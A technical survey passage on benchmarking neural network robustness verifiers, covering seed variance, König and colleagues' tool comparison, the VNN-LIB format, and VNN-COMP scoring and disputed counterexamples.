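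The drawback of shrinking weights is that it also limits how strongly the network can respond to its input. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks with certified training generally do far worse on unaltered images, and that the balance between accuracy and robustness depends on how researchers tune the training.

A benchmark from the CORA verifier team varies training while keeping the architecture fixed. Its nine networks combine three data sets with three training methods, two of which are designed to make verification easier. In 2026 the best tools solved 152 of its 180 instances, 127 by finding a counterexample and only 25 by proof. SuperSimple solved 147. The total score combines all nine networks, so it doesn't show which verifiers gain from which kind of training.

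### The same recipe with a different seed

Architecture and training procedure don't fully determine how robust a network will be. Le and Cao tested this with the ten MNIST networks mentioned earlier, which differed only in their random seeds, and with ten more trained on a second data set. All twenty were four-layer ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections) with ordinary rather than certified training. The second data set contained images of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the networks had to classify by whether they showed frost. Le and Cao converted these images to grayscale and shrank them to the size of MNIST digits.

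They stopped training each network once it reached a test accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, so that all ten would be about equally accurate. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several ℓ∞ radii, allowing five minutes per image. To check whether a seed that gave good results on some images would also do so on others, they compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50.

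| Data set and radius | Average proven (%) | Standard deviation between networks (points) | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars, 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
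| Mars, 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the share of images proven robust had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, about 500 times as large. The gap in this share between the best and worst networks reached 83 points.

Sampling error cannot explain the MNIST result, because with 100 images and an average of 54% it would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The high correlations confirm that some of these networks were easier to prove robust than others, even on new images. On the Mars images at a radius of 0.0006, however, sampling error could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, and the observed value was 5.9. The seeds may have made little difference there, which would also explain why a network's result on one half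 predicted so little about its result on the other. With only ten networks, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the lowest, 0.31, runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

The MNIST spread also looks less extreme when expressed as a radius. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the average share of proven images fell by about 30 points for every 0.001, so a difference of 28.9 points corresponds to a change of about 0.001 in the radius, or one-seventh of 0.007. In this range, a modest difference between networks therefore becomes a large difference in verified accuracy. The study also counts only proofs, so part of the spread may come from timeouts rather than from networks that fail.

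Le and Cao compared the spread with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. The spread on MNIST was clearly larger than any of these improvements. For the Mars images they used the largest standard deviation across six radii, 11.8 points, which was significantly above every improvement except the largest. That test is weak, because the standard deviation at the other five radii was at most 6.3 points. The methods in the 11 papers were also meant to make networks provably robust, whereas the networks Le and Cao compared them with had ordinary training, so the spread in those papers may be different. Still, training one network per method cannot show that an improvement comes from the method rather than the seed.

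One response is to train several networks and keep the most robust one, since a proof applies to that specific network anyway. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. They are right when the aim is to compare training methods, but someone who needs one robust network can reasonably choose the best seed if they then measure its robustness on new images. The chosen network's advantage would probably last on new MNIST images, but much of it could disappear on new Mars images.

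### What published files would fix

If researchers published their network files and the exact list of images, verifiers could run on identical instances, and the seed would no longer affect the comparison. Without the network file, a second team following the same MNIST recipe could train a network on which α,β-CROWN proves almost everything or almost nothing. Shared images would also make small differences between verifiers easier to detect. The yearly competition already publishes its networks, specifications and every tool's results.

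Readers could calculate whichever percentage they wanted if a paper stated, for each image, whether the network misclassified it, the verifier proved it robust, an attack succeeded or the verifier ran out of time. For filtered benchmarks, they would also need the results for the images that the designers removed.

Publishing files does not make a small sample more representative, and one network is not enough to measure how much results vary with the random seed. Comparing training methods requires several networks per method and more images, but verifying ten networks on 1,000 images each takes about 100 times as long as verifying one network on 100.

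## Comparing verification tools across papers

Readers often compare verifiers by setting results from two papers side by side, which can mislead even when the networks and images are public. For example, two results from 2025 make SDP-CROWN and Clip-and-Verify look equally strong. Chiu and colleagues (2025) report that SDP-CROWN proved 49% of images robust for a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A. Zhou and colleagues (2025) report 48.5% for their method, Clip-and-Verify, on a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A-Adv.

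SDP-CROWN used a radius of 24/255 in the ℓ2 norm, and Clip-and-Verify used 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Neither ball contains the other, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other. The networks also have different weights, because Chiu and colleagues retrained those used for SDP-CROWN to limit how much they magnify changes in the input.

Both papers test BICCOS, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, and its results depend heavily on the setting. In the ℓ∞ test, it proved 48.5% of images robust, close to the upper limit of 50%, the share on which attacks failed. In the ℓ2 test, it proved only 20%, although the limit was 55.5%. Without a shared tool, a reader could mistake such a gap for a difference between methods.

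### Three recent papers side by side

A third recent paper, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), uses the verifier Marabou to search for each image's critical radius instead of testing at a fixed radius. The paper's version of Marabou stores the combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out. A combination that is impossible at one radius is also impossible at all smaller radii, so the search can skip it when it later tries a smaller radius.

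The table compares the main image tests in the three papers.

| | Clip-and-Verify | SDP-CROWN | Incremental Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | defined for any ℓp |
| Radius | 0.3 (MNIST), 2/255 (CIFAR-10) | 0.3 or 1.0 (MNIST), 8/255 or 24/255 (CIFAR-10) | searched to within 0.001 |
| Images | probably 200, since every result is a multiple of 0.5% | first 200 test images | 1,000 MNIST test images |
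| Networks | seven from earlier studies | nine, retrained from known designs | one from the 2021 competition |
| Time per image | limit of 200 s on one of the networks | averages up to 309 s for branch-and-bound tools | average of 234 s |
| Hardware | graphics processor | one V100 graphics processor | ordinary processor |

No instance appears in more than one column. Zhou and colleagues claim state-of-the-art verified accuracy on several benchmarks, and Chiu and colleagues write that SDP-CROWN consistently outperforms state-of-the-art verifiers. Each claim may be right for the norm it concerns, but neither paper's results include the other's method. Elsaleh and colleagues compare their version of Marabou only with Marabou without the added memory. Their version found the critical radius for 185 of the 1,000 images, and the one without the added memory found it for 160. This shows that the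 addition helps, but not how the tool compares with others.

Reusing earlier settings makes some comparisons possible. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) tests a new verifier, built on the CORA toolbox, on eight benchmarks from the 2024 competition and compares it with that year's top five tools. The new verifier matched the best result on four of them. Zhou and colleagues also used competition benchmarks, but took many of the results for other tools from the competition's reports. On one set of 30 CIFAR-10 instances, Clip-and-Verify combined with BICCOS proved 27. BICCOS alone proved 25 on the same hardware, so these two results are directly comparable. The same table lists 11 proofs for the OVAL verifier, but that figure comes from the 2021 report, so the gap also reflects different hardware and an older program. It may also reflect different images, since the table labels the benchmark "oval22".

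### König and colleagues' controlled study

The largest controlled comparison so far is the 2024 study by König and colleagues. They reviewed earlier evaluations and found that researchers typically tested a new method on a few benchmarks, most often single networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that it was often unclear how they had chosen the rival tools. König and colleagues considered the yearly competition an improvement, but objected that its total scores do not show whether two tools solve the same instances.

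For their own study, they collected 79 networks from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and sampled 100 images for each. They ran eight complete verifiers with default settings and a limit of one hour per instance. VeriNet, nnenum, Marabou, Neurify and BaBSB ran on CPUs, with one core and 3 GB of memory each, while β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB ran on GPUs. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

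All instances used the ℓ∞ norm, at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, or about one to ten brightness steps. The main analysis used 0.012, about three steps. In an earlier workshop paper, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues explain that this was a median of the values they found in the literature, which ranged from 1/255 to larger values such as 0.05. Using a median makes the study typical of earlier work, but is not otherwise a reason to focus on 0.012.

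### Reversals among the CPU tools

The table shows results for ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, with 2,500 instances per data set. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples. "Only" counts the instances that no other CPU tool solved.

| Tool | MNIST solved | MNIST proven | MNIST only | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 proven | CIFAR-10 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 16 | 841 | 20 | 31 |
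| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 18 | 76 | 26 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 995 | 20 | 400 | 6 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 748 | 26 | 915 | 20 | 119 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 161 | 23 | 307 | 0 | 0 |

Neurify ranks fourth by instances solved on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10, while nnenum drops from second place to last. The norm, radius and time limit were the same on both data sets, so a change in these settings cannot explain the reversals.

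Much of the difference arose because the tools could not process some of the networks. Neurify returned errors on 1,000 of the 2,500 MNIST instances, mostly because it could not read the format of the input images. It solved 58% of the other 1,500, which is much closer to VeriNet's 72% of all of them. On CIFAR-10, every CPU tool returned such errors on at least 1,400 instances.

nnenum fell mostly because it ran out of memory, which happened on 1,024 of the 1,100 CIFAR-10 instances it could process. But a larger memory limit might not have helped. When König and colleagues gave nnenum 30 GB on MNIST, it did not solve many more instances and mostly ran out of time instead.

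At a radius of 0.012, the two data sets also tested different abilities, mainly proving robustness on MNIST and finding counterexamples on CIFAR-10. Of the 1,913 MNIST instances that at least one CPU tool solved, 1,744 were proved robust, while 946 of the 972 solved on CIFAR-10 had counterexamples. If only proofs count, nnenum comes first on both data sets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is only 26 proofs to 20.

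The split between proofs and counterexamples is not fully reliable. König notes in the 2025 thesis that verifiers sometimes contradict each other and that some do not return counterexamples by default. The study counted such instances as robust.

### Measuring what each tool adds

A tool that solves few instances can still be valuable if no other tool solves them. König and colleagues measured this in two ways. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is the number that would be lost without it:

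MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

The Shapley value of a tool v, a measure from game theory, is the average number of new instances v adds when the tools join the set one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. This score can be calculated without going through every order. If k tools solve an instance, each of them joins before the other k − 1 in 1/k of the orders, so each gets 1/k of a point.

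Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 6, B solves 1 to 5, and C solves 6 to 8.

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

A solves the most instances, but its marginal contribution is zero because B and C together solve all of them. The Shapley value still gives A credit because A would contribute a lot if B were missing. C solves fewer instances than B but gets equal credit because no other tool solves instances 7 and 8.

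The "only" columns in the CPU results show marginal contributions. On MNIST, ranking the tools by marginal contribution almost reverses their ranking by instances solved, with Neurify first and VeriNet last. König and colleagues mainly report relative values, which divide each tool's contribution by the total for all tools. Neurify's relative value of 0.25 on MNIST represents only 26 instances, about 1% of the benchmark, and its 0.75 on CIFAR-10 represents 119.

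Combining tools brought a modest gain. On MNIST, running nnenum and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 1,817 instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

### GPU tools and the cost of hardware

The GPU tools also changed places between the data sets. These are their results on the same ReLU instances at 0.012, where "only" now means that neither of the other two GPU tools solved the instance:

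| Tool | MNIST solved | MNIST only | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

β-CROWN, which König's thesis calls αβ-CROWN, solved the most MNIST instances but none that the other two had both missed. BaDNB went from last on MNIST to first on CIFAR-10. Software support was again a major cause, since König and colleagues attribute BaDNB's many MNIST failures to unsupported networks and other technical errors.

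The effect of tool support was even clearer for networks that use tanh instead of ReLU. VeriNet solved 556 of 600 MNIST instances and none on CIFAR-10. β-CROWN solved 319 on MNIST and 497 on CIFAR-10, while MN-BaB returned errors on every instance from both datasets.

König and colleagues also compared the tools at equal cost. At the cloud prices they used, a GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small CPU machine, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. The GPU tools still led, with β-CROWN solving 2,245 of the MNIST instances and BaDNB solving 2,217 of the CIFAR-10 instances.

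Readers can't convert times in a GPU paper into times in a CPU paper at a fixed rate, because the rate depends heavily on which machines are compared. In the workshop paper, König and colleagues wrote that a GPU machine with 32 processor cores cost only around 1.4 times more than an equivalent CPU machine.

### What changes at other radii

On both data sets, the CPU tools rank in the same order over all nine radii combined as they do at 0.012, and so do the GPU tools. On MNIST, for instance, VeriNet solved 15,800 of 22,500 ReLU instances, nnenum 15,144, Marabou 9,457, Neurify 8,206 and BaBSB 3,716.

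On MNIST, totals over all radii hide changes at individual radii. Most of the other CPU tools solved far more instances than Marabou at small radii, but at large radii Marabou was competitive or better. Its marginal contribution among the CPU tools was 20 instances at radius 0.012 and 784 over all nine radii, more than four times the 180 that 20 per radius would give. On CIFAR-10, the number of instances each CPU tool solved stayed fairly stable across the radii. The Shapley values of the GPU tools were also mostly stable on both data sets.

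The study's overall ranking therefore does not hold at every radius, but choosing 0.012 did not create it. The large reversals between MNIST and CIFAR-10 already occur at one radius, and they come mainly from the networks, the data and what the software could process. The clearest effect of changing the radius is Marabou's rise on MNIST, so a paper that tested only large radii on that dataset would have made Marabou look much stronger.

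All nine radii are well below the usual MNIST values of 0.1 and 0.3. König and colleagues ran nnenum and VeriNet on MNIST at 0.2, and each still solved some instances that the other did not. They did not test the other six tools at that radius, so the full ranking is unknown.

### Limits of the study

The study covers only ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 results for BICCOS show that success in one norm can carry over poorly to another. It also uses a single time limit, which affects the ranking of the GPU tools. On MNIST, MN-BaB solved many instances faster than β-CROWN, but β-CROWN solved more within the one-hour limit. On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB was also faster than BaDNB on a large share of instances. With a short enough limit, MN-BaB could have come first on both data sets.

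Default settings are a reasonable way to learn what an ordinary user would experience, but they can understate what a tool can do. König and colleagues ran the CPU tools through DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each verifier's format. They acknowledge that DNNV's version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone one, and that standalone versions might have avoided some of the errors.

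König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition, where developers could adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance, and got different results. β-CROWN was the only GPU tool with a positive marginal contribution in any of the three categories. They think the difference most likely comes from the number and variety of networks, since the competition's image robustness benchmarks had 17 networks and their own study had 79. Advance preparation is another plausible reason, because it would remove many of the errors that caused the reversals in their study. In the competition's category for convolutional and residual networks, the CPU tool Marabou solved 36 instances that no other tool solved, though it solved only 122 in total, compared with 312 for β-CROWN.

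The tools have also changed since the 2024 study. Marabou's results on OVAL21, for example, improved between 2021 and 2026. The study's exact counts are therefore a poor guide to choosing a verifier today.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The rankings of newer versions of the tools still change between benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that CORA came fifth on safeNLP, a language benchmark, but tied for first on SAT ReLU, where it solved all 100 instances. nnenum scored 90.4 on safeNLP and 44.0 on SAT ReLU. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on both, so only the order of the other tools changed. CORA solved 982 safeNLP instances, slightly more than the tools in third and fourth place, but ranked below them because it lost points for one penalty.

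Troxell and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 using instances designed to be robust. The ranking of five current verifiers changed from one construction to the next. Their test removes a weakness of the 2024 study, which had no independent way to check most of the proofs it counted. Every instance calls for a proof, which also reduces the mixing of proofs and counterexamples that complicated the CIFAR-10 results. Unsupported networks were still a problem, because nnenum could not process 77 of the 225 instances. Its total therefore still depends on which networks it can read as well as what it can prove.

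## Shared formats and the yearly verification competition

Nobody can compare two verifiers on a network that only one can read, whatever the norm and radius. Unreadable files and unsupported layers caused many of the reversals in König and colleagues' study. The field's main solution is two shared file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, has required both since 2021 and standardizes the hardware and scoring.

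### What the formats fix

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a general format for trained networks. An ONNX file lists the network's operations, the connections between them and the weights, so a network trained with one software package can run in another. VNN-LIB is a format for describing the property to prove. It started as a subset of SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose logic solvers.

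Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes, and the input (0.5, 0.3) belongs to class 0. In VNN-LIB 1.0, local robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs, and Y_0 and Y_1 are the scores of the two classes. The last line requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the right one, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. A verifier proves robustness by showing that no input meets all the conditions, and disproves it by finding one that does. With ten classes, the last line becomes nine alternatives joined by "or", one for each wrong class.

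The file lists only the range of each input, without a norm or radius. The same radius can mean different things in different papers because of standardized units, rounding to 0.031 and clipping. The ranges already reflect these choices, so two verifiers that read the same file check the same region. However, a reader has to work out the radius from the ranges, and the file doesn't record why that radius was chosen.

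VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express everything researchers wanted to verify. Its gaps, according to Ladner and colleagues, included linear arithmetic and properties that involve several networks. Without linear arithmetic, an input region had to be a box or a collection of boxes, which rules out ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. Benchmark designers got around such limits by building the missing part into the network. For example, the ml4acopf benchmark, which concerns power grids, computes sines and cosines inside the network because the format had no way to write them. An ℓ2 ball could be described the same way, by adding an output equal to the squared distance from the original input and requiring it to be at most ε². The verifier would then have to bound the squares as well.

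Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. It also has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. Version 1.0 had neither, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted.

The 2026 competition was the first to use version 2.0. All 24 main-track benchmarks came in both 1.0 and 2.0, and four others in a secondary track came only in 2.0. Between two and five of the thirteen tools scored points on each of those four. Since every main-track problem also had to fit version 1.0, the main track still used boxes in practice.

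Translation is another way to make tools comparable. DNNV, the program that König and colleagues used, converts formats and rewrites some unsupported operations into supported ones. Its developers, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, tested it on 19 benchmarks in 2021. With DNNV, the verifier Planet could run 16 of them instead of 5, and nnenum 13 instead of 1. A shared format alone would not have achieved all of this, because a tool that can read an ONNX file may not support the layers in it.

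### How the competition works

According to VNN-COMP's website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and first ran in 2020. The organizers introduced the common formats and hardware in 2021, then added fully automatic evaluation and a standard format for counterexamples in 2022. They later raised the penalty for wrong answers, and in 2025 they dropped the bonus for speed.

The organizers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have a graphics processor and either 32 or 8 cores. Because the machines are matched on cost rather than hardware, a tool that runs well without a graphics processor can use more cores. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the 32-core machine.

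A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown". The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and a tool with a negative total gets zero.

Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. In 2025 the language benchmark safeNLP had 1,080 instances and cersyve, a set of control problems, had 12. One more correct answer was worth about 8.3 points on cersyve and 0.09 on safeNLP.

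The competing teams vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The vote probably favors problems that most tools can process, since α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on two of the nine extended benchmarks. Seven of the nine moved to the regular track in 2026.

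These are the regular-track scores for both years:

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
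| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | – | 0 |

In 2025 α,β-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. In 2026 a newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. Its team built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. The same two tools led the extended track, and PyRAT came third in both tracks.

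### What benchmark designers still choose

Whoever proposes a benchmark for the competition chooses its norm, radius, inputs, networks and time limits. The main restriction is that the time limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* covers 25 benchmarks, many of which have nothing to do with images, including aircraft collision avoidance, database software and chatbot safety. Nine clearly test whether a network gives the right answer on an altered image: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, ViT, VGGNet16, traffic signs, YOLO, MetaRoom and distribution shift. ReluSplitter is partly about images, and three others have no detailed description. So even an agreed radius for images would cover only about a third to a half of the benchmarks.

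The image benchmarks also differ widely in the changes they allow. The table gives time limits from 2026 and includes one benchmark that was new that year.

| Benchmark | Allowed change | Size of the change | Instances | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | all color values, ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 200 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs | all color values, ℓ∞ | 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 | 45 | 480 s |
| VGGNet16 | from one pixel to the whole image, ℓ∞ | not stated | 18 | 20 min on average |
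| MetaRoom | camera moves or turns | for example 0.00001 m or 0.00025° | 100 | 3.5 min on average |
| Distribution shift | a digit is sheared by a generative network | a ball in the generator's coordinates | 72 | 5 min on average |
| Challenging Certified Training (2026) | all color values, ℓ∞ | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 60 | 6 min on average |

When designers explain their choice of radius, they usually base it on the network or the tools. Challenging Certified Training uses the radius each network was trained for. For ml4acopf, the power grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the size of the change depending on whether a simple attack could find a counterexample.

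The traffic-sign radii seem to be in brightness steps. If so, Risse and colleagues' distances imply that no classifier can be both correct and robust on every sign at the two largest radii, which exceed the limit of about nine steps.

MetaRoom represents a camera movement as a box. Its designers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier receives only these ranges. As with changes in lighting, the box also contains images that the movement would never produce, so a network might withstand the movement and still fail the benchmark.

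### Tuning to known benchmarks

One objection is that developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, whereas an ordinary user with a new network has no such preparation. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set 8 May as the deadline for new benchmarks and 30 June for the tools' final scripts, which left more than seven weeks for tuning. Many benchmarks also return from year to year. The NNV team writes that it tailors its method to each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version of its tool only to reproduce its competition results.

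The organizers limit this advantage by keeping the exact instances secret until the teams have fixed their settings. Designers supply a program that generates the instances from a random seed, so a team may know the networks and how the images will be chosen, but not which images. This does not help with problem sets that stay the same every year, such as the 186 aircraft collision-avoidance problems.

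NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, and it came second in 2025. That shows a tool can do well without tuning. Measuring how much the other tools gain from tuning would require running each one twice, once with its competition settings and once with its defaults. The organizers listed reducing tuning as a goal after both the 2025 and 2026 editions.

The 2025 results, like those from 2021, offer little evidence that teams gain much from proposing their own benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks. Its tool came first or tied for first on 14 of the 16 regular benchmarks, and other people had proposed 11 of those 14.

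Drawing new instances each year makes progress hard to measure. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, a bigger increase than sampling error would explain for two random draws of equal difficulty. But NeuralSAT also rose, from 112 to 137, although both years' reports list the same version of its code. The 2026 instances may have been easier, or the listed version may be out of date. Using the same instances every year would show whether the tools had improved, but it would also make the benchmark easier to tune for. The organizers have suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress.

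### What the totals hide

König and colleagues' objection that total scores hide complementary strengths also applies to the 2026 results. Bright finished seventh, mainly because it supports only certain kinds of ReLU networks and entered just 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000.5 points and PyRAT, which finished third overall, scored 995.4. The two tools look about equally good on networks that Bright supports, but the overall ranking makes PyRAT look far better.

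Breadth is a strength in a verification tool, so it is reasonable for the total score to reward it. The total shows which tool handles the widest range of problems. Users with one type of network need the separate results for each benchmark. Anyone can calculate marginal contributions or Shapley values from the published outcomes.

Scaling by the best tool causes a different problem, because one tool's result changes every other tool's score. ACT's 200 reported proofs on ViT, which nobody has confirmed, set the maximum for that benchmark in 2026. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 there instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck 90.2 instead of 55.5. If some of ACT's proofs are false, the other tools' scores are lower than they should be.

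### Disputed answers and rounding errors

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which is right, but rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Computers round after each operation, and different processors may perform the operations in a different order. An input that only just changes the network's answer on one machine may therefore not change it on another.

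The organizers first noticed this in 2025, and published two sets of results. The official ranking counted a counterexample only if it also worked on the evaluation machine. The alternative ranking allowed an error of one millionth. The choice had a dramatic effect on CIFAR-100:

| Tool | Proofs and counterexamples credited, no tolerance | Score | Wrong answers with tolerance | Score with tolerance |
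|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 190 + 0 | 100 | 19 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 67.9 | 0 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 45.3 | 0 | 66.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 27.4 | 4 | 40.3 |
| CORA | 0 + 10 | 5.3 | 0 | 7.8 |

NNV fell from first to last. The official scoring also contradicted itself. The benchmark had 200 instances, but NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so the organizers credited both a proof of robustness and a counterexample on at least 19 instances. One of NNV's methods is statistical and gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain how it reported so many proofs.

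SobolBox benefited even more. It searches for counterexamples and reports a proof if the search suggests there are none. Its developer calls this approach "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs, while α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 647 of the 1,080 instances. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs therefore conflict with a counterexample, but the official ranking penalized it for only 21 wrong answers there.

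Even when the correct answers were known in advance, the scoring did not use them. All 50 instances in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN found one for each. Yet CORA earned points for wrongly reporting 18 instances as verified, and NeuralSAT for 12. The organizers said afterwards that they would explore using known answers to decide such cases.

These errors changed little at the top of the ranking. With the tolerance, the first four places stayed the same, and only NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth. However, the best tool for CIFAR-100 differed between the sets of results.

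For 2026 the organizers wrote stricter rules. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the allowed region, and they run it through the network with a fixed version of the software. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If the network's output meets the conditions exactly, the tool gets its points, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but proofs by other tools also stand.
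- Otherwise the tool gets a penalty.

Suppose a counterexample must make the wrong class score at least as high as the right one, and a submitted input falls short by 0.00005. The tool that submitted it gets 10 points, and so does a tool that reported a proof for the same instance. This seems to have happened at least once in 2026. On a 50-instance benchmark about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools received credit for 17 counterexamples each. The 34 proofs and either tool's 17 counterexamples add up to 51, one more than the number of instances. No tool received a penalty on that benchmark.

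Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it can't settle borderline cases independently of the software, but it does make the competition's decisions repeatable. One drawback is that the limit is fixed at 0.0001, so dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 would bring many more inputs within it without changing any classifications.

Strict checking can penalize a tool for errors other than faulty reasoning. Agate finished last in 2026 because of its 955 penalties, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances but scored zero on that benchmark because of 86 penalties. If those 86 answers had counted as "unknown", it would have beaten PyRAT to third place overall by about one point. The competition counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together,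 so a penalty total does not show how often a tool's proofs are unsound.

The organizers eventually want verifiers to support each claim that a property holds with a proof that another program can check, just as verifiers must already support each claim of a violation with a counterexample. Researchers have started to build verifiers that produce such proofs, but the competition does not yet require them.

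### Formal standards

An official standard could in principle settle what the competition leaves open. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the most relevant one, ISO/IEC 24029-2, in 2023. Its stated scope is how to select, apply and manage formal methods, such as verification, to assess the robustness of neural networks. The scope mentions no particular norm or radius.

It would be hard to set a single radius for all neural networks, because it would have to suit inputs as different as pixels and engine sensor readings. Even in aviation, where regulators must approve safety-critical software, the people who propose a benchmark choose how much the inputs vary. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, partly to give researchers a realistic case from a regulated industry. In its robustness problems, between 2 and 16 sensor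 readings vary by 5% to 40%, a range the company chose.

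## One agreed radius or results at every radius

Researchers can agree on a radius without a standards body. Using the same radius makes their results comparable even if the choice is arbitrary, so they can all use 8/255 without a good reason to prefer it to 7/255. Alternatively, they can report results at every radius, so that nobody has to choose one. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly to compare networks rather than verifiers.

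### RobustBench: one radius by convention

The public leaderboard of *RobustBench* uses radii set by convention. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and, in a separate ranking, 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. The organizers took these values from earlier papers, assuming that changes of this size do not alter what a picture shows.

The organizers test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous ones, and the network's score is the share it classifies correctly after all four. This score is an upper bound on robustness. The organizers decided against using proofs because provable lower bounds are often far below a network's true robustness, especially if the network was not trained with verification in mind.

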